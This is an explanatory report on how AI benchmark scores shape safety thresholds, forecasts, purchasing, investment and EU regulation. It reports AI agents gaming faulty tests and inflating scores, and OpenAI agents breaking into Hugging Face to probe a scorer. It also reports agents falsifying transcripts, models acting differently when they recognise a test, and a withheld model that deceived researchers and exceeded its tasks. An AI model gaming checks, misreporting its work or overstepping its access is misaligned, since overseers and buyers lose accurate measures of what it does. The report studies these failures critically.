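Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. The record also showed agents a method that worked, so permission may not be the whole explanation. Still, the same model can have very different false-pass rates depending on what the harness lets it see. If agents can read each other's work, their attempts also aren't independent, although the usual margins of error assume they are.

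Impossible tasks also contributed to a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the incident for METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks with no solution. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

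The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They could already produce the answers their tasks required, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway.

### Why rankings can change

Gaming can upset a ranking because some agents exploit a grader's gaps more than others do. Let *g* be the share of an agent's failed tasks on which the tests have a gap it could exploit, and *h* the share of those gaps it does exploit. If there are no other false passes, the false-pass rate is

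a = g × h

The benchmark's builders can reduce g by writing better tests, though a more capable agent may find gaps that a weaker one would miss. The model's training strongly affects h.

Suppose 22% of failed tasks have a gap, close to Rajan's lower figure. One agent completes 50% of the tasks and never exploits a gap, so it scores 50%. Another completes 45% and exploits 60% of the gaps it meets. It gains 0.55 × 0.22 × 0.60, or 7.3 points, and leads with 52.3%. If it exploited only 1% of the gaps, it would gain about 0.1 points and correctly rank second.

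Ordinary benchmark runs may contain far fewer false passes than attacks suggest. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan found that an attacker could pass 9 of 112 tasks with wrong code, but judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models to be wrong. Some of those 12 errors may have been unintentional. Both counts are lower bounds. TestJack, an audit that used different runs and a different rule, rejected 43.5% of DeepSWE's passes.

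METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much cheating can change a model's score. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's estimated time horizon, the length in human working time of tasks it completes with 50% success, was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lower figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The higher figure would presumably have put it ahead of both. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR considers none of these values reliable.

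### Is counted cheating still useful evidence?

One could reply that cheating is informative if evaluators count and report it. A company choosing an agent to run unsupervised should want to know how often it breaks rules, and an ordinary score doesn't show this. The counts also differ enough between models to be useful. Sediqin and colleagues found a tenfold difference between agents in how often they passed without any traceable computation.

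Counting successful cheats also shows how much cheating could have affected a score. A cheating run doesn't reveal whether the agent could have done the task honestly, so the evaluator can only calculate the score twice, counting successful cheats first as failures and then as passes. If successful cheats make up 1% of runs, the two scores differ by one percentage point and the benchmark is still usable, but if they make up half, the gap is 50 points. The lower score is enough for a buyer, but not for someone assessing danger, because it may understate what the model can do.

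The calculation depends on detecting the cheating, and both of the quick methods AISI examined were unreliable. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, which slows publication. Transcripts can be wrong too, since agents in the Hugging Face case had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

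A test for cheating also has a grader. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised such a test and chose the answer they thought would score well. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that models can't be trained on them, but a model may still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test. A low cheating rate is therefore better evidence of how a model behaves when it expects to be graded than of how it behaves otherwise.

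## How scores enter developers' roadmaps, safety thresholds and forecasts

Long before customers see benchmark scores, AI developers use them to help decide what to research and whether to release a model. Forecasters inside and outside the companies also extrapolate from past scores to estimate when AI will be able to do a given kind of work.

### From launch metric to training target

OpenAI reports results on a range of public and internal benchmarks with each new model, partly to track its own progress. When it withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, OpenAI explained that faulty tests can give a false picture of what models can do, "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities." (A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.)

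A research manager who saw the top score on SWE-bench Verified level off in early 2026 might have decided that models were reaching a limit in coding and moved people to other work. In fact, many of the remaining tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Another manager might have pursued the last few points, and one way to gain them was to train a model that was better at guessing or remembering the function names in the hidden tests.

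A popular benchmark can also become a template for training data. Collections such as SWE-Gym provide tasks much like SWE-bench's for training agents. The same kind of test then supplies both the training reward and the launch score.

This arrangement favours work that software can check. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but developers find it harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well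 than people did.

This pattern could have causes other than benchmarks. Customers pay well for coding tools, and a developer would want reliable rewards for training even if nobody published a leaderboard. Separating these causes would require knowing which training tasks a developer bought or built, and why, but companies usually treat that information as a trade secret.

### Thresholds that depend on tests

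The leading developers have safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a "Medium" risk level for a model's ability to act on its own, and OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for that level. The framework's second version has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold, so that the company can respond before a model reaches one of those levels.

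In tests of dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is a more serious error than overestimating it. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half the tasks in a test. A model completes 55%, but the grader wrongly fails a fifth of its completed tasks, so it scores 44% and the company releases it without the safeguards. An overestimate would cause delay and expense, and after several false alarms a company may take the next one less seriously.

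A weak scaffold can cause a much larger underestimate. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. The same model would have scored below any threshold between those figures with the first scaffold and above it with the second. Outside developers can also build a better scaffold after a model's release, so OpenAI's framework called for repeated testing before, during and after training.

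Broken tasks can make a threshold impossible to reach. If 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, as OpenAI's audit implied, a rule triggered by a score of 85% would never have applied to an agent that didn't cheat, however capable it was.

### When the tests stop working

A saturated test shows only that a model is at least as capable as the test can measure. Evaluators can respond by writing harder tasks, as OpenAI did when it built a second ExploitBench from recent software flaws. If no harder tasks are ready, they have to rely on other evidence.

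In June 2026, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's estimate of the model's time horizon unusable. METR tried counting the cheating runs as failures, counting them as successes, and discarding them. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence is weaker than a working test would provide. The trend makes a sudden jump in capability look unlikely, but safety thresholds are partly meant to catch such jumps.

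OpenAI also had to approve the published evaluation. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the automation of research by AI be a plausible cause. It doesn't set a pass mark on any particular test. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

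Benchmark scores are still used to measure the rate of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results of eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

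A threshold of two falls inside both ranges, so the index can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it has.

The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the second explanation is right, benchmark tuning affects a number relevant to a safety threshold.

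METR also used evidence other than the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

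### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Test results can also stop a launch. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Observers had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up a valuable product.

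These tests measured how the model behaves, so the dangerous error is a score that is too high, rather than too low as in a capability test. If a grader passes a deceptive answer, or the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the model looks safer than it is.

The case is good evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad result, but weaker evidence about models that pass. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less such behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. By that reasoning, the low cheating rate of the later GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's tests isn't enough on its own to establish a real improvement.

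### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the most influential measure in AI forecasting. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly sharing METR's chart of it, often to argue that AI will soon replace much human work. The chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

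The usual version is the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert, and the agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and times them on the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. The agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

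p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, then p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

h / 4^(1/b)

Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of 10 hours, but b is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The first agent's 80% horizon is then 2.5 hours, while the second's is only about one hour. Someone who needs reliable work would much prefer the first, though both agents have the same headline score. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably.

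GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

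### What the number depends on

Long tasks are expensive to write and to time. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, up from 170, but only 31 took eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. When Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, METR warned that measurements above that level were unreliable. The Decoder notes that only five tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer. The November update added much longer tasks, though METR again had to estimate how long they would take people.

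The kind of task matters as well as the length. METR's tasks are self-contained, can be graded by software, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but quite different horizons. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. The human times come from people new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code might need much less time.

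Even within the suite, equal steps on the scale don't represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

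The human times are uncertain too. The forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could also affect the doubling time.

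For a forecast, the doubling time usually matters more than the current horizon. Suppose the best agent has a 40-hour horizon and we want to predict when agents will reach 167 hours, about a month of work. That takes roughly two doublings, or 7 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months and 14 months at the older rate of one every seven. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter, agents would reach 167 hours only about four months later at the recent rate. The same error matters more for a safety threshold set at a fixed horizon, because it could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold today.

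*How to game the METR plot* argues that the smooth trend is nearly a tautology, because developers are trying to improve on these kinds of tasks, METR mostly adds models likely to set a record, and the logistic curve turns each extra solved task into further progress along the trend. But the curve can't determine how quickly models solve more tasks, and METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. The point about developers' targets is harder to answer, because if developers train hardest on short, checkable coding tasks, time horizons could grow faster than the ability to do other work, and changing the curve would not reveal this.

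### Forecasts built on the horizon

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, used METR's measurements as the basis of its model for predicting when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. The term means an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new task suite and faster trend.

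By August the group had become less confident in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the growth will speed up, and different assumptions give very different dates. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

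The group changed its forecasts much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every contributor now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029.

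The biggest single influence was METR's study of Anthropic, not the time-horizon chart. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. That is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, where 0.9 is the increase METR measured on the benchmark index. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. With the same 80% share, that range gives an AI-driven pace of 1.2 to 2.6 times the old one.

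The forecast therefore still depends heavily on benchmark scores, but it's harder to see how. Scores go into Anthropic's index, the index into METR's estimate, and the estimate into the model, along with METR's judgement of evidence that the public can't read. Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. These methods share some of the same evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and says the modelling may contain errors.

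*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of this gap is to be expected because METR's tasks are, as METR warns, cleaner than real jobs. The estimates were also converted from the Epoch index rather than measured by METR.

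Naam's comparison of growth rates raises a more serious problem for forecasters. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If real work lagged behind the benchmarks by a constant factor, a forecaster could push every date back, but that doesn't correct for a difference in growth rates. The record covers only four months at one company, and a change in the mix of tasks staff gave the agents could have affected it. If the slower growth persists, the benchmark's doubling time will be shorter than that of the work forecasters want to predict.

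## How scores enter purchasing, investment and research budgets

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces benchmarks to hardware tests that helped customers choose among a growing range of computers. Government buyers had to compare vendors fairly and relied on standardised tests, while private companies could use cheaper, less rigorous methods. There is reasonable evidence that AI scores still help companies draw up shortlists, but much less for the common belief that they also steer investment.

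### What buyers do with a score

Ganhotra says coding scores regularly appear in sales decks and executive briefings, and describes a hypothetical engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" and reorganises a team around the model. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers as evidence that real buyers use scores.

That survey, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), covered chief information officers from 15 industries and also drew on conversations with more than two dozen buyers. It found that companies increasingly use outside benchmarks as an "initial filter" when choosing a model. Ganhotra fairly calls this "routine input", but a filter only decides which models get a closer look. Buyers still relied on internal tests and feedback from their developers. Security and cost had also become more important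 relative to accuracy, and one buyer explained that most models were now good enough for most tasks.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published the survey, has a financial stake in the result. The only outside benchmark named in the finding is LM Arena (now Arena), a website where people compare two anonymous models' replies and vote for the better one. Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz co-led a $100 million investment in the company behind Arena. The investment was announced about three weeks before the survey came out. The finding may still be right, but an independent survey would be more convincing.

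In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed a small sample of 19 people in the United States: eight in product roles, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. One software developer had never seen anyone launch or cancel a product because of a benchmark, but a research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another engineer explained that a good score settles little. If every model gets between 70% and 80% on a legal test, a law firm still doesn't know whether that is good enough to rely on, or how its own lawyers would have scored.

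Scores do sometimes decide the outcome, according to the interviews. The researchers labelled ten transcript passages as describing a decision made directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing an influence on a decision, and two as describing no influence. These are counts of passages, not people, and they include passages from academics, for whom beating a benchmark can determine whether a paper gets published. The sample also included few people who had decided against using benchmarks.

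Usage data are consistent with buyers favouring high-ranked models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) matched Arena ratings to traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the text in the matched data. But that band is wide enough that, on the usual rating scale, a model at the bottom of it would still win about 30% of votes against the leader. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the ratings caused the usage. Customers may have found these models through their own tests, and some traffic came from software that picks a model automatically.

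### An invented purchase

Suppose a company is choosing between two coding agents. On a 500-task benchmark, agent A passed 315 tasks (63%) and agent B passed 300 (60%).

The company wants to know how the agents will do on other tasks of the same kind. If it has only the two overall scores and treats them as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −3 to 9 points. Task-by-task results would help, because both agents took the same test. If A alone passed 45 tasks and B alone passed 30, the standard error falls to 1.7 points and the interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points. A is still the better choice if everything else is equal, but the test hasn't established that it is the better agent.

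Picking the top entry from a long leaderboard adds another bias, because the leader was probably lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this "winner's curse" inflated the top score by more than one percentage point on seven of 14 benchmarks. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the winner's curse estimated for the current leaders.

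If the grader passes 10% of the tasks A failed and 5% of those B failed, and never fails completed work, the misgrading formula gives true success rates of 58.9% for A and 57.9% for B. A's lead shrinks from three points to one. The five-point difference in false-pass rates doesn't erase the lead because false passes can occur only on tasks an agent failed. With B's false-pass rate at 5%, A's would have to exceed about 12% for B to be the better agent.

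A fairly small grading error can reverse a purchasing decision without changing which agent is better, because the agents' prices also matter. Suppose agent A costs $3 per attempt and agent B costs $2, and a company has 1,000 tasks a month. Its staff notice every failure and finish the task for $50. Using A costs an extra $1,000 a month. By the benchmark scores, A completes 30 more tasks than B, at an extra cost of about $33 each. That is less than the $50 for staff to finish a task, so A is worth buying. By the true success rates, A completes only ten more, at about $100 each, so B is the better purchase.

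### Do serious buyers run their own trials?

One could object that no sensible company would buy an agent this way, and buyers do at least say they want trials. In the 2025 survey, one buyer commented that "it's hard to pick without really trialing things and getting employee feedback." Business users surveyed for an article in Fortune (2026) wanted to see a product work on their own messy data before committing to it.

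*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what companies do in practice. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had deployed or were piloting agents. They also ran an online survey that drew 306 responses, 86 of them about agents in deployment or pilots. The interviewed teams chose models by trying the most powerful ones available and comparing the results on their own work. This suggests that they relied on their own tests, though public scores may have influenced which models they considered most powerful.

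These trials were often informal. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. The other five built their own test sets, four of them out of existing material such as support tickets. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's work and 52% had a model judge it, often in combination.

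Some teams had good reasons not to build a test set. A team whose agent prepares insurance requests, for example, may find out how well the agent works only much later, when a payment fails or a patient's approval is delayed. In regulated industries, collecting and labelling examples could take months.

Pan and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as estimates for all companies. They recruited participants largely through professional networks and events for agent developers, so the participants probably test more carefully than ordinary buyers. The participants also built their own agents, and a company that buys a finished agent may have less opportunity to swap models and compare results. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of buyers, so the share that run proper trials is unknown.

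A small trial also can't reliably detect a small difference between agents. If the results of the two agents in the invented purchase differed as often on the company's tasks as on the benchmark, a trial of 100 tasks would measure the gap between their scores with a standard error of about 3.9 points. The company would need roughly 640 tasks to distinguish a three-point lead from chance. A small trial is much better at detecting a large problem, such as an agent that scores 60% on the benchmark and 30% on the company's own code.

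Catching the problem early matters more than it used to. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that companies were becoming reluctant to switch models once they had written an agent's long instructions and safeguards around one model.

### Do scores move investment?

Deshmukh (2026) writes in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* that benchmarks "attract billions in investment". The article reports record investment alongside high scores but doesn't show that the scores caused the investment. Investment could easily have raised the scores instead, since it pays for the computing power that improves them.

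Studies of financial markets offer closer evidence, but they test the effect of new models rather than scores. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), shares of companies heavily exposed to AI outperformed those of the least exposed by about 1.1 percentage points in the three trading days around 29 releases from leading developers, after an adjustment for the market as a whole. The difference was about 0.3 points around 36 releases from other developers. Investors apparently care who releases a model, but a launch reveals its price, features and scores together, so the effect of the scores can't be isolated. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also examines market movements around releases and has the same limitation.

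One case in March 2025 looks more like a reaction to performance. Alibaba announced a model that it said matched DeepSeek's R1 with about a twentieth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its Hong Kong shares rose by more than 8%. But *Alibaba shares surge after it unveils reasoning model* (Pan and Goh, 2025) reports that the Chinese government had promised more support for AI the day before. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which investors would welcome whatever its score.

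There is little evidence beyond testimony on how benchmark scores affect investment in start-ups. One venture capitalist told Hardy and colleagues that benchmarks were a poor guide to whether a young company would succeed, and that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda". Other investors may give high scores more weight.

A cleaner test of whether scores affect investment would look at cases where a score was corrected but the product had not changed. OpenAI's withdrawal of support for SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026 was an event of this kind, but it came in the same week as a model launch, which would make its effect hard to isolate. If a developer's valuation moved after a leaderboard was regraded, and there was no other major news that day, the score would be the likely reason. Without such a study, the claim that scores affect investment is plausible but largely undocumented.

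### The business of ranking

Investors have put money into the companies that produce rankings. The company behind Arena was valued at $600 million in its first funding round in May 2025. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that its next round nearly tripled that valuation.

Arena's income comes from a service that sells detailed performance data to AI developers and other companies. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the service launched in September 2025 and was earning at a rate of $30 million a year by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the revenue may not recur.

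Some of these customers are the developers that Arena ranks, and they cite its rankings when they launch models. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies whose debt they rate pay their fees. A developer unhappy with its rank could quickly cut its spending, which gives Arena a reason to keep large customers happy. But Arena's data would lose much of its value if the public stopped trusting the rankings. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, thanks users whose votes help sustain "a free and independent platform", and treats the revenue as a sign that the business will last.

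Even if nobody buys a better rank, a developer that pays for detailed data on what Arena's users like can train its next model to please them, whether or not this makes the model more useful to anyone else. Arena competes for the same budgets as companies that supply human feedback for training. Sacra, a research firm, describes a similar business at Design Arena, which sells AI developers private evaluations and datasets of its users' preferences.

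Developers had reasons to tune models for Arena before it charged anyone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that participants may pursue a leaderboard's metric at the expense of real usefulness. Deshmukh recounts that Meta submitted a specially optimised version of Llama 4 Maverick to Arena, while the public version reportedly did worse. This happened in April 2025, months before the paid service existed.

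Small gains in rank may also be worth more as models' scores get closer together. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between Arena's leader and its tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. They also found that developers improved most in the categories where they trailed. A gap ten points larger was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Developers may have been trying to rank higher, or fixing weaknesses their customers had noticed.

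### DARPA, ImageNet and research money

Quanta Magazine makes one of the boldest claims about benchmarks and public funding, that a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped bring on an "AI winter". In its account, the benchmark showed that the most advanced AI could do no better than supposedly "dumb" statistical methods, and funding dried up for 25 years until a neural network's victory on ImageNet in 2012 revived the field.

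Hardy and colleagues describe almost the opposite effect. DARPA's speech tests gave researchers a clear goal and a quick way to measure progress, which made the field easier to enter and helped it grow. Both accounts can be true if the benchmark moved support from one kind of AI to another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA's use of shared tasks and data encouraged a shift from symbolic AI, which relies on hand-written rules, to machine learning.

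The 1987 scores were not the only cause of this. DARPA was also paying for research, so it had the authority and money to make others adopt its tests. A funder that has already decided to reward measurable progress will give weight to whatever benchmark it chooses. A more common explanation for the AI winter is the commercial disappointment of rule-based "expert systems". Work on machine learning also continued through those 25 years. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how researchers began sharing test datasets in the late 1980s and made them central to the field for decades.

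The evidence that a benchmark changed researchers' minds is stronger for ImageNet. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) says that AlexNet, the winning network of 2012, is widely acknowledged as the start of the move to deep learning. A conference on deep learning followed within a year. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning had carried a stigma, and that overcoming it took striking results on a benchmark everyone understood.

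Funding probably followed, since grant committees rely on researchers' opinions. But these accounts describe a change in scientific opinion and don't trace how much research money moved because of it. Faster graphics processors and the prospect of commercial products would also have attracted money to deep learning. The benchmark contributed a result that sceptics found hard to dismiss.

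## How scores enter law and regulation

Unlike buyers, who can ignore a benchmark they distrust, companies must comply with a law that relies on one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes the EU's AI Act as the most notable law of this kind. Even this Act names no test and sets no pass mark. In the US and the UK, government testing of AI models is voluntary, at least formally.

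### The EU's AI Act

The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators judge with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission may also put a model in this class by deciding, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that it is equivalent to one with such capabilities. *Annex XIII*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria for that decision, including benchmarks and evaluations, the number of parameters, the training data and the computing power used in training.

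The only number in Article 51 is for computing power. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can change this figure and add benchmarks through secondary legislation, but the figure had not changed as of July 2026. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the figure as an initial threshold that benchmarks should supplement, and adds that these benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks.

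In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published a proposal for doing this, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from many models' scores on several benchmarks. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, and a standard technique called principal components analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures this shared variation. In simplified form, a model with scores x₁ to xₙ has a capability of

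C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the analysis supplies the weights w. The regulator then picks a reference model, and any model whose C is at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities.

Combining tests limits the effect of a fault in any one of them. If the weights add up to 1 and a faulty benchmark has a weight of 0.2, a 20-point error in its score changes the combined score C by only four points. But the errors don't average out if a model has seen the answers to all the tests, or if its developer has made it underperform on all of them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose safeguards against deliberate underperformance, an expert group to oversee the choice of tests, and an update every six months.

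A harder problem is that the method gives most weight to tests whose scores rise and fall together, so a test of a rare but dangerous skill might get very little weight because models' results on it don't follow their general ability. The suggested benchmarks, such as GPQA-Diamond for science and HumanEval for programming, also consist of questions and short problems, so they measure little of what a model can do as an agent.

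### What developers must do, and how the EU enforces it

In the EU, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. A code of practice gives more detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. Eriksson and colleagues note that its first two drafts gave benchmarks as an example of best-in-class evaluation. The final version, from July 2025, calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, but each company defines its own levels of risk. Scores therefore have legal weight in the EU largely through thresholds that companies set themselves.

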